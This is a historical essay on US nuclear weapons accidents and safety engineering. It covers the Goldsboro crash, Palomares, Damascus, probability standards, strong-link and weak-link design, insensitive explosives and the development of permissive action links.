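Weapon 2 fell without a parachute and buried itself, leaving a crater five feet deep and about nine feet across. People at the site at first assumed that its high explosive had detonated. Groundwater slowed the digging, and the recovery team took about a week to reach the primary, some 20 feet down. Bickelman concluded from the position of the parts in the hole that the explosive had not detonated. Brodie wrote in an internal Sandia history in 1987 that it had detonated on impact. Bickelman's earlier account is more convincing, because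 the explosive surrounds the core and its detonation would hardly have left a primary to recover.

The timer in Weapon 2 gives a rough idea of when the bomb came free. An object that falls from rest for 12 seconds drops about 2,300 feet (½ × 32 × 12², ignoring air resistance). Bickelman similarly estimated that the arming rods came out at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, though he warned that nobody knew how fast the bomb was already moving. The aircraft had probably broken up near 9,000 feet, so the bomb may have stayed with the wreckage most of the way down. Searchers found the bomb's rack with the release pins still in place and a large piece of the aircraft attached.

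The most alarming find was Weapon 2's arm/safe switch, because its indicator pointed to "arm". Inside, the rotating parts had broken away from the contacts, and all the evidence suggested that the contacts had never reached the armed position. Sandia concluded from a detailed analysis that the shock of the crash had turned the indicator drum.

When the National Security Archive published that analysis in June 2014, it wrote in its first summary that the weapon could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the contacts. Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014) preserves the wording. The Archive revised the text within two days and now describes Weapon 2 as not close to detonation. The revision fits the evidence better, because the timer had not finished and the high-voltage battery had not fired. There would have been no high-voltage power even if the switch had been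 intact and at "arm".

The turned drum still matters for Weapon 1 because that bomb's timer had finished and both its batteries had fired. If the break-up had jolted its switch to "arm" without damaging the contacts, nothing else in Bickelman's account would have stopped the firing signal.

Sandia's analysts faulted the lanyards and urged the Air Force to speed up a modification that was already under way to remove them. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, had complained about the lanyards in 1959, but he wanted a replacement better suited to operations. Seven weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with modified Mark 39s aboard. The low-voltage batteries in one of them fired even though its arm/safe switch was at "safe".

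### The best-known claims about Goldsboro

Most modern accounts rely on a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department. Eric Schlosser obtained it for his book *Command and Control* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* reports that Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. One had no effect in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. That left a "simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch", which a short circuit might have bypassed. Jones concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. His account agrees with the 1961 findings on Weapon 1, but his point about the short circuit is an engineer's judgement about what could have happened. Investigators found no sign that a short circuit had begun.

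Popular accounts often turn this into the claim that three of the four safety devices failed, which Michael Krepon attributes to Jones in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013). "Failed" is misleading because one of the three was never meant to work in flight and the other two did not break down. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* more accurately describes three of the four devices as "actuated". They responded to the fall as they would have in a real attack. The weakness was in the design, because a wreck could produce almost the same physical signals as a deliberate release.

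Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps it needed to detonate (Connecticut Public, 2013). His total differs from Jones's because he was counting steps in the arming sequence and Jones was counting safety mechanisms, but by both counts only one barrier remained.

McNamara's more famous remark comes from the notes of a January 1963 meeting between Defense and State Department officials, where he argued against predelegation, partly because of the danger of accidents. According to the notes, he said that in two crashes, one in North Carolina and one in Texas, only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Investigators at Goldsboro described an open switch, not two wires that nearly touched, so his phrase is best read as a loose description of the short circuit that Jones later worried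 about. The Texas crash was probably that of a B-47 bomber near Abilene in 1958, in which the high explosive of a Mark 39 detonated without a nuclear yield. No public record shows that this bomb had come close to firing as designed.

Defenders of the weapon reply that it behaved as its designers intended. The 1961 report supports them, since Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) transcribes an internal Sandia film in which safety engineers say that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated. Both descriptions are accurate. The arm/safe switch worked, but the design left a four-megaton bomb with one effective barrier after a kind of crash that the Air Force had good reason to expect.

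Wellerstein also points out, in reply to skeptical readers, that the danger at Goldsboro was a firing signal from the bomb's own electrical system. They had doubted the danger because an implosion bomb is so hard to set off by accident, but that difficulty was no protection against such a signal.

### The thirty other switch incidents

One engineer in the film also gives reason to doubt the reliability of the last switch. He says that there had been "some 30-some incidents" in which it "was operated inadvertently", and that the Goldsboro bombs were fortunately free of the problem. Other Sandia documents support him. A safety review quoted in Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* gave priority to weapons carried by aircraft, partly because of "the frequency of Ready/Safe Switch incidents".

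The number does not yield a failure rate, because the engineers do not say how many switches were in service or for how long. Suppose that 2,000 switches were in use for five years, a total of 10,000 switch-years. Thirty incidents would then mean a 0.3% chance per switch per year. With 20,000 switches the figure would be 0.03%. (Both totals are invented.)

Even the right total would not establish how likely Weapon 1's switch was to fail. That switch had to stay at "safe" through a few minutes of violent motion and stray electricity, so a yearly average taken mostly from bombs at rest could badly understate the risk. The average could also overstate it, because "inadvertently" may cover crew members who turned the switch by mistake, which was not a danger once everyone had left the aircraft. The thirty incidents show that the switch could move to "arm" when nobody wanted it to, but they do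 not support any particular probability of an explosion at Goldsboro.

### Errors about yield and missing cores

The Mark 39 had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its warhead yielded 3.8 megatons in its only full-yield test. The physicist Ralph Lapp put the yield at 24 megatons in the popular account that Jones was correcting. The Goldsboro bombs were set to explode on hitting the ground, which would have drawn soil into the fireball and produced heavy fallout. Wellerstein estimates that fallout could have reached fatal levels over nearly a thousand square miles.

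A second error is the claim that the bombs had no nuclear cores. An account on Hansen's page describes them as "without nuclear capsule", although the page also includes a correction that they were sealed-pit weapons. The account may have confused Goldsboro with another accident. In February 1958 a B-47 collided with a fighter near Savannah, Georgia, and the bomber's crew dropped a Mark 15 bomb into the sea off Tybee Island. Nobody has found it, and the Air Force maintains that it had no core.

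The secondary, or fusion stage, of Weapon 2 at Goldsboro is also still missing. It contained a significant amount of highly enriched uranium. The recovery team gave up, and the government bought an easement over the field to prevent digging there.

### Palomares, the Minuteman silo and Damascus

At Goldsboro the arming sequence ran when it should not have, but other weapons accidents involved different failures. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, on the Spanish coast, and four hydrogen bombs fell. Two hit the ground hard enough to detonate their high explosive, which spread plutonium over farmland. A third landed largely intact, and the Navy recovered the fourth from the Mediterranean in April. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to South Carolina.

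None of the four bombs produced a nuclear yield. After a similar crash near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, the Air Force stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert.

The Pentagon defines one-point safety for a single weapon, but bombers often carried several. Scientists at Los Alamos worried that one accidental detonation could set off the weapons beside it, a possibility they called POPCORN. They studied it in 1960 and again in 1975, when the Atomic Energy Commission was told in a letter that "there may be a problem", according to Stevens's history in the National Security Archive.

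On 5 December 1964, two airmen went into a Minuteman missile silo near Vale, South Dakota, to investigate a security alarm. According to Petersen's (1965) *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle*, they tested a circuit by pulling out a fuse, putting it back and watching a relay. The third time they put the fuse back, there was a violent explosion. One of the small rockets that push the re-entry vehicle clear of the missile during flight had fired. It knocked the vehicle loose, and the 1.2-megaton warhead inside fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. The fall tore away the warhead's power supplies, which left it electrically inert.

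Petersen, who went to the site for Sandia, was more troubled by the recovery than by the fall. The head of the bomb disposal team was certain that the high explosive had broken up, but an expert from the Livermore laboratory doubted it. To find out, they had to X-ray the warhead, which meant moving it first. The Livermore expert planned to hoist it nose down in a nylon cargo net. Petersen wanted the warhead isolated from the crane in case stray currents in the ground reached it, but the missile's rocket engineers feared that the net would build up static in the cold, dry air. They agreed on a cable with high electrical resistance, which would let static drain away slowly. The X-rays later showed no cracks in the explosive and no damage to the core.

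The Air Force had been ready to do all this without the laboratories that designed the weapon. Petersen warned that a mistake could have left the warhead more dangerous than the accident had. He recommended that the laboratories respond to future accidents whether or not they were asked.

The accident at Damascus, Arkansas, also began with maintenance. On 18 September 1980 a technician working on a Titan II missile dropped a heavy socket from his wrench, which fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. The missile's liquid propellants ignite on contact with each other. Crews spent the night trying to decide how to handle the leak, and about eight and a half hours after the socket fell, the missile exploded. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 other people and threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Recovery teams found the warhead intact, with no radioactive contamination.

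In both silos the warhead survived a failure elsewhere in the system. Designing a warhead to withstand a fall or a blast does not protect people working beside tons of toxic, explosive propellant, and the Damascus accident killed a man even though the nuclear weapon did not fail.

### The official count and what it leaves out

The United States acknowledges 32 accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. They include the loss, burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon, and radioactive contamination. Goldsboro counts as one accident, although two bombs fell, with very different results. Some early accidents involved bombs whose cores were stored separately, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The total therefore does not measure how often the country came close to a nuclear explosion.

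The official summaries are also incomplete. The Department of Defense said that, for diplomatic reasons, it could not identify where overseas accidents had happened, except for Palomares and Thule. The armed services did not always share what they knew within the government either. They were reluctant to give Carlson the accident data he needed for his 1959 safety study at Sandia.

The number also depends heavily on how officials distinguish an accident from a lesser incident. Through the Freedom of Information Act, Schlosser found records of at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving 1,250 weapons. That is more than twenty times the official figure, for a shorter period. Most of these events were probably far less serious than Goldsboro, but the inadvertent switch operations would probably appear in this larger set.

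Mishaps continued after 1980, when the published list ends. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and they sat unguarded for hours. No missile was damaged, but for a time nobody responsible for the warheads knew where they were.

Outsiders know much less about accidents in other countries. The well-established Soviet losses are mostly those too large to hide, such as the missile submarine K-219, which sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube, and the Komsomolets, which sank in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published anything comparable to the Sandia reports on individual bombs. Britain has released some information, and British officials also worried about POPCORN. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published no list of accidents, but that is not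 evidence that they have had none.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. It is India's best-known mishap, and it became public because the missile crossed a border. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, but Pakistani officers had to decide what to make of an incoming missile from a nuclear-armed rival before anyone told them it was a mistake.

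## Engineering a weapon that stays safe in a crash or fire

After the Palomares crash of 1966, Pentagon officials and weapons engineers tried to agree on how small the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be. Under the existing requirement, the probability that a random component failure would set off a warhead during storage, transport or handling could not exceed one in a million. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001; S2C stands for safety, security and control) explains that the figure had no unit, so it could have meant one in a million per weapon, per year or per accident.

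Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw a political danger in the one-in-a-million figure. If each of ten thousand weapons had that chance of exploding, the country would face a risk of about one in a hundred. Sandia's engineers, however, had meant the figure to apply to each weapon involved in an accident. In March 1968 Walske issued a standard that treated ordinary conditions and accidents separately.

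| Situation | Highest permitted probability of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal environments, before launch | One in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before launch | One in a million per warhead in each accident or exposure |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | One in ten thousand |

A weapon must survive normal environments in full working order. It is not expected to work after an abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire, but it still must not explode. The limits apply to malfunctions in a warhead that has received no arming signals, not to a person arming the weapon on purpose. One-point safety has its own limit.

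### The standard for a single weapon and for the whole arsenal

Brodie's 1987 history, as summarised by the National Security Archive, gives another version of the standard. It puts the limit at one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, in both normal and abnormal environments.

For normal environments, the two versions agree fairly well. A risk of one in a billion per weapon lifetime, multiplied by ten thousand weapons, gives one in 100,000 over the lifetime of the arsenal, a level treated as politically acceptable in Walske's discussions. Wolfgang writes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that a weapon's lifetime can be 30 years or more. Spread over 30 years, the risk is about one in three million a year. Spread over ten years, it is one in a million a year, which matches Brodie's figure.

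For accidents, the versions of the standard agree only if accidents are rare. If one weapon a year is in a serious accident, a limit of one in a million per accident is also one in a million per year. Four weapons fell at Palomares, so the limit for that crash was four in a million. The records Schlosser obtained list 1,250 weapons in accidents and incidents over 19 years, or about 66 a year. Not all of those events were as severe as a crash, but if they had been, the standard would have allowed an annual risk of about one in 15,000.

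Based on informal conversations, Walske expected the new limits to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. But no test programme could have shown that a weapon met them, because engineers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million.

### The problem of the charred circuit boards

In 1968 Sandia put Stevens in charge of a small department to find a better approach to safety. He distrusted the usual method of drawing a tree of everything that could go wrong and multiplying the probabilities. Contractors who used it produced risk estimates with more than ten zeros after the decimal point, though nobody had the accident data to support such numbers. His staff tried an exact analysis of the circuit of an imaginary electric stove with switches like those in early nuclear weapons, but there were far too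 many possible failure paths for even Sandia's fastest computer to examine.

Laboratory tests between 1969 and 1972 showed that the problem was worse than it had seemed. Printed circuit boards in weapons sat in plastic that insulated one circuit from another. When the engineers heated the boards, the plastic charred and began to conduct electricity. Every type they tested did this within some range of temperature and time. In a burning weapon, current might therefore bypass an open switch through the charred plastic, even though the circuit diagram showed the switch stopping it.

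The finding applied to the W72, a warhead already in production for the Walleye glide bomb. The factory had made about five. Sandia asked the government to halt production and recall them, then added fuses to prevent the high currents that could damage the boards.

In response, Stan Spray's group in the department stopped trying to predict how a whole weapon would behave in a fire and looked for a few parts whose behaviour they could predict from well-understood physical properties. They arranged the weapon so that its safety depended on those parts alone. By mid-1969 they had the basic idea, which became Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS).

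### Two strong links and a weak link

The parts needed to fire the detonators sit inside an exclusion region, a space surrounded by a tough insulating barrier that keeps out stray electricity from lightning, broken aircraft wiring or charred boards elsewhere in the weapon. Power for a real detonation can enter only through two strong links. These are rugged switches that each block power until they receive their own specific signal.

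One strong link responds to a signal of human intent. At Goldsboro that signal was a plain 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft can easily supply by accident. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia manager, had proposed in the 1960s to replace it with a pattern that would not occur by chance. A later Sandia report, *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, describes the purpose as "an unambiguous communication of intent" to detonate. Modern versions use a sequence of 24 binary digits, and the switch locks if any digit is wrong. There are about 16.8 million such sequences, but the risk is not one in 16.8 million, because electrical faults do not produce digits at random and might repeat a simple pattern. Designers therefore choose an irregular sequence and keep it out of the circuits until a person supplies it. The sequence is usually not secret because it is meant to prevent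 accidents, while a coded lock keeps out thieves and disloyal crews.

The other strong link responds to the proper flight path. A missile warhead, for example, should undergo strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it re-enters the atmosphere. Sandia began developing sensors for this in the late 1950s and called them "goofproofers" because they protected against handlers' mistakes. Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, as the National Security Archive recounts from Stevens's history. A flight sensor alone would not have been enough at Goldsboro, because the bomb's fall resembled a real drop.

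Even a strong link will eventually fail if a fire is hot enough, so the weapon also has a weak link. This is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Designers place it where it heats up along with the strong links. It has to fail before they do, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the fire could open a path for the current.

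### What two links at one in a thousand achieve

Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who advised the government on weapon safety, wrote that tests and analysis supported a failure rate of better than one in a thousand for a single strong link in a wide range of accidents. Two links that fail independently therefore give

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million,

which just meets Walske's standard for accidents.

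The calculation depends heavily on the two links failing independently. Suppose that 1% of each link's failures come from a cause that defeats both at once, such as a crash that crushes them together. The shared cause contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, and independent failures contribute (0.99 × 0.001)², or about one in a million. The joint risk is therefore about eleven in a million, eleven times the limit, although each link is as reliable as before. A third link exposed to the same cause would hardly help, just as another officer would hardly help if all of them trusted the same forged message. To keep the total near two in a million, shared causes could account for no more than about 0.1% of failures.

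For this reason designers give the two links different mechanisms as well as different signals. *Weak link-strong link*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Citizendium, describes very different designs for the two sets of links, and design guidance from Sandia National Laboratories calls for "independent failure causes among layers". The weak link also helps because it is meant to fail first in heat, the most obvious shared cause of failure. But a laboratory can measure one link's failure rate far more easily than it can show that fewer than one failure in a thousand would affect both. The assumption that the links fail independently is therefore the weakest part of the one-in-a-million claim.

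The way the armed forces used a weapon could also remove the benefit of having two links. The B61-5 bomb, which entered production in late 1977, was the first with most of the new safety features. The Air Force wanted to carry it on the F-4, an older fighter-bomber that could not send the bomb the right signals after take-off. It therefore required a switch on the outside of the bomb that let the ground crew bypass one of the two safing components. Under the proposed rules, the crew would bypass that component when the bomb was loaded and leave it bypassed throughout the time on alert.

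Sandia objected that stray voltages in F-4s had already caused several incidents in four years, including one that operated a safety component in a bomb. A review team visited a NATO base in West Germany and recommended approval anyway. Sandia's member of the team thought the crew could have waited until shortly before take-off to use the bypass, but he did not press the point because the F-4 was about to lose its nuclear role. By the calculation above, bypassing one link raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand.

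### Insensitive high explosive

ENDS keeps electricity away from the detonators, but a crash or fire can still set off the high explosive directly and scatter plutonium, as at Palomares and Thule. In a project called Crescent, Sandia and Los Alamos tried to prevent this by protecting the explosive with a strong case and insulation. Stevens reports that this would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, and he doubted that the Air Force would want it.

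In April 1972, a joint study group from the two laboratories recommended that the next bomb instead use insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to detonate by accident. The explosive would probably be based on a compound called TATB. According to a congressional panel that Drell led in 1990, conventional high explosive may detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, whereas insensitive high explosive needs an impact at more than 1,000.

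The main drawback is weight. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a primary needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier. A bomber can carry a somewhat heavier bomb without much trouble, but on a submarine missile extra weight means a shorter range or fewer warheads, and the Navy chose conventional explosive for the W88. Technicians also cannot simply replace the explosive in an old warhead, because the implosion depends on it. The warhead needs a new primary, which during the Cold War required nuclear tests.

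The engineers also disagreed about how much safety added to the price of a weapon. The B77 bomb of the mid-1970s was to have both ENDS and insensitive explosive. When its cost rose sharply, the Livermore laboratory blamed ENDS and said that Sandia's design was making new weapons too expensive. The government cancelled the bomb in December 1977. According to Stevens, who had good reason to defend ENDS, later reviews attributed the cost to new technology in almost every part of the weapon.

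### The Fowler letter and the burned boards

New designs did not make the thousands of older weapons still on alert any safer. In the 1959 study that described safety as "playing percentages", Carlson had also asked the Pentagon for a single policy that weighed every hazard by its likelihood and consequences. By the end of 1973, the tests on charred boards had convinced Peurifoy, then Sandia's director of weapon development, that the risk from bombs on aircraft was much higher than anyone had assumed. He wanted to fit four older types of bomb with the new safety system.

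When Peurifoy's staff presented the plan to Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, some were indifferent and others opposed it. The opponents, who prevailed, argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research. Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, then took the plan to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme in Washington, but he did not pursue it.

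Fowler put the warning in writing on 15 November 1974, in what some Pentagon officials called the Halloween letter. He proposed that over ten years the government retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with new designs. In the meantime, Sandia wanted the defense secretary to be told of the danger and the armed forces to keep these weapons on quick-reaction alert only where national security absolutely required it.

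Graves and Donald Cotter, the defense secretary's chief adviser on nuclear weapons, came to Sandia for a briefing. Spray showed them parts of weapons that had been burned and crushed, including a charred circuit board. They were so angry that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason". The National Security Archive suggests they took the display as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Spray's group kept giving the "burned-board briefing", and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen it.

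In 1975 the Pentagon agreed to a joint study of the whole stockpile. According to Brodie's history, the reviewers could not predict, for any weapon, the point at which certain abnormal environments might cause a nuclear detonation, or even calculate "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". Sandia then drew up its own priorities, listing four weapons as "time urgent": the B28 bomb, the B53 bomb, the Nike-Hercules air defence missile and the Genie, a nuclear rocket that fighters could fire at bombers.

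In March 1979 the Pentagon accepted Sandia's plan for the stockpile in principle, but agreed to two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more studies of ten systems and excluded seventeen. The services eventually carried out three retrofits and made other improvements by retiring weapons early or changing where they kept them. In 1987 Brodie still listed the same four weapons as a concern.

### The case for waiting

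Senior officials had reasons for moving slowly. No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, so they thought it acceptable to do more studies and let better weapons gradually replace the old ones. Retrofits would take factory time from new weapons, and the Pentagon accepted them only where they did not interfere with new production. The engineers also could not say how much safer a retrofit would make a weapon, so retrofits were hard to compare with other uses of the money.

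Some officers objected that Walske's limit gave the armed forces no credit for preventing accidents, because it applied after an accident had begun. Ending airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons, for example, greatly reduced the overall danger but brought no weapon closer to meeting the limit of one in a million. In the early 1990s Brodie responded to this complaint by proposing standards in two parts, one for preventing an accident and one for limiting its effects. The Department of Energy adopted a version for its own operations in 1996, but the Pentagon kept its older standards.

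The complaint about credit for prevention is the best of these arguments. The argument from the clean record is much weaker, because even if each of the 32 acknowledged accidents had carried a 1% risk of a nuclear explosion, ten thousand times the limit, there would still have been a 72% chance of no explosion. Uncertainty about how unsafe a weapon was could justify taking it off alert until someone found out, as Fowler had proposed. That would have reduced readiness somewhat but required no factory time.

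### The SRAM missile and the Drell panel

The longest dispute was over the Short-Range Attack Missile, or SRAM, which carried the W69 warhead and sat on B-52 bombers parked ready to take off. Fire was the obvious danger. In September 1980, an engine caught fire on a B-52 carrying SRAMs at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The fire burned for hours while a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons.

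Peurifoy invited the relevant officials to Sandia in February 1988 to hear about the safety of older weapons and got no reply. That summer a review for the Department of Energy, led by the consultant Gordon Moe, warned that attention to safety had waned and that the risk of an accident would stay unacceptably high until officials dealt with these weapons. Sandia's president wrote to the department in 1989 and also got no answer. Progress began only after Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989, heard Peurifoy's briefing and promised to raise the matter with the energy secretary.

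The Pentagon then commissioned a safety study, and Robert Barker, who held Cotter's old post, insisted that it estimate probabilities. Sandia's engineers had long argued that nobody could predict how such hardware would behave in a fire, let alone calculate the risk. Yet when the study appeared in July 1990, its estimates supported the engineers. They had been right to distrust tiny risk figures calculated without data, but a rough estimate could still show that a weapon was not safe enough.

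By then the Washington Post had reported the dispute, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered the missiles off the alert bombers in June. In December he made the peacetime ban on loading them permanent. Stevens gives most of the credit to Moe, Peurifoy, Glenn and the press leak. He admits that others might tell the story differently, and his account plainly gives one side.

The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists, Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine weapon safety. Their report of December 1990 was the first broad public account. About half of the stockpile had ENDS at the time, and about a quarter had insensitive explosive. The panel also reported that new three-dimensional computer models had shown earlier two-dimensional ones to be misleading, and that an accidental explosion was more likely to scatter plutonium, or even produce a nuclear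 yield, than designers had believed. Weapons that had passed every earlier review were therefore less safe than their certificates implied.

### What is public about the present stockpile

Brodie concluded that any assembled nuclear weapon has a "nonzero probability" of detonating unintentionally. Stevens went further, writing in a line quoted by the National Security Archive that the public should realise that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". A probability of one in a million per accident is thus a design target supported by physical reasoning and tests of parts, not a frequency that anyone has observed or could observe.

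The United States has since retired the four "time urgent" weapons and the SRAM. Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, writes that passive safety features now allow the laboratory to claim safety levels of one in a million and one in a billion, with no underground nuclear tests and only limited other testing. Sandia assesses the stockpile every year, and its assessors have separate funding and managers from the designers. This separation guards against the reluctance to admit mistakes that Peurifoy encountered in 1974, but the assessors still work for the same laboratory, and outsiders cannot check most of their evidence.

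Three American missile warheads, the W76, W78 and W88, still use conventional high explosive. The Air Force plans to replace the W78 with a warhead that uses insensitive high explosive. Technicians put fresh conventional explosive in the Navy's W88 during a recent major refurbishment.

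## Permissive action links

Strong links and weak links protect a weapon from fires and crashes, but they were not designed to stop someone from setting it off deliberately. Around 1960 that was a pressing problem in Europe, where allied air crews were to deliver American bombs in a war and American custodians were supposed to keep control of the bombs until the president released them. The discovery that the custodians had almost no real control led to permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks inside nuclear weapons.

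### The sentry and the alert aircraft

In late 1960 a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, saw allied fighter-bombers at one airfield ready to take off with American nuclear bombs attached. The only sign of American control was a young soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if a pilot tried to leave without orders. The soldier said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

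Agnew told the story decades later in a Sandia documentary. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014) places the story in West Germany. He also told it at a conference, but in the version in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, the aircraft is "German (or Turkish)" and the exact details are "hazy". A bullet would have caused almost no nuclear yield in a one-point-safe bomb, though it might have killed the sentry, so the advice was less reckless than it sounds.

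Representative Chet Holifield sent the inspection group's report to President Kennedy less than four weeks after the inauguration. In his covering letter (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961), he called the custody system "fictional" and singled out the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey. He also complained that the Defense Department had not given Congress the information about NATO that the law required. The committee later asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft, according to a National Security Archive study that OpEdNews reprinted as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*.

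Agnew's remedy was a coded switch inside each weapon that would block the arming circuits. An allied air force could then hold a complete bomb without being able to use it. He showed the committee an early version with a four-digit code split between two custodians, who each knew two digits. They connected a decoder by cable and entered the code, and the switch opened thirty seconds to two and a half minutes later.

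### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the services and the NATO commander all opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," and thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. They had some reason to worry about delay, because a weapon that needs a code from headquarters can't be used until the code arrives. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, mentioned a four-hour communication delay in a discussion of NATO's weapons in February 1961, but the surrounding details are censored.

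Kennedy suspended the supply of further weapons to allied forces while officials studied the problem. In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened, he asked for urgent measures to strengthen control. By 1 May 1962, when officials briefed the Joint Committee, he had decided to resume the supply. On 6 June he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

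Wiesner's advice to Kennedy accompanies the order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do, in increasing order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle.
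4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by troops. He left the legal question to others. The equipment could not fully protect against seizure, because that required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed one.

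Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes. The cheapest would cost $2.9 million and lock only the Jupiter warheads and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Many bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Some bombs would get only a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, although it was likely to be close to the front.

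To reassure the services, Wiesner pointed out that headquarters could give the number to the American custodian in the field, and so "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". This was a large concession, because the locks let the president keep control but did not require him to, and a commander under pressure could ask for the numbers early.

Installation was slower than popular accounts suggest. Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, states that the government had carried out the order by September 1962, almost two years earlier than Wiesner had estimated. But in March 1963 the programme still needed a National Security Council memorandum, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), to raise its priority. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some weapons had locks, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not. Kennedy sent orders for the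 American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's explicit permission.

### Why the services accepted the locks

The generals accepted the locks because locked weapons could be deployed in more places. NATO planned to use short-range nuclear weapons against a Soviet armoured invasion of West Germany, so the weapons had to be near the border. There the enemy might capture them in the first days of a war, or a junior officer about to lose his position might fire one in desperation. The locks reduced both dangers. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has assembled much of the public information on PALs, makes this argument in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), a message to a cryptography mailing list.

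For these weapons, the Joint Chiefs were wrong that no device could serve both safety and readiness. A lock let a commander send a weapon forward early and still prevent its use, instead of protecting it in a guarded depot far from where he would need it. But wider dispersal offset some of the safety the lock provided. With more weapons in more places, more could burn, go missing or fall into enemy hands, and an invading army could mistake the dispersal for preparation to fire.

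The programme remained incomplete after attitudes changed. In 1974 a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, led the defense secretary to discover that many short-range weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted them. Installation took another two years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, the type Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap in 1962.

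### From three digits to twelve

The main types of lock are public, although the wiring is not. The letters in the table are the official categories.

| Type | Code | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four | Blocked access to arming parts; later versions let two people hold half the code each |
| A | Four digits (five in some accounts) | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads, opened with a portable device |
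| B | Four digits | For bombs; a crew could operate it from some cockpits; later versions limited the number of tries |
| C | Six digits | Limited tries; most accounts leave it out, and it may be a late version of B |
| D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, for unlocking groups of weapons, training or disabling a weapon |
| F | Twelve digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

Limiting wrong entries makes a code much harder to guess. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so someone trying one a minute could try them all in about a week. A custodian who knew two of the digits would need less than two hours. If the weapon disabled itself after ten wrong entries (an illustrative figure), someone who knew none of the digits would have a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code, one in 100,000 for six digits and one in 100 billion for twelve.

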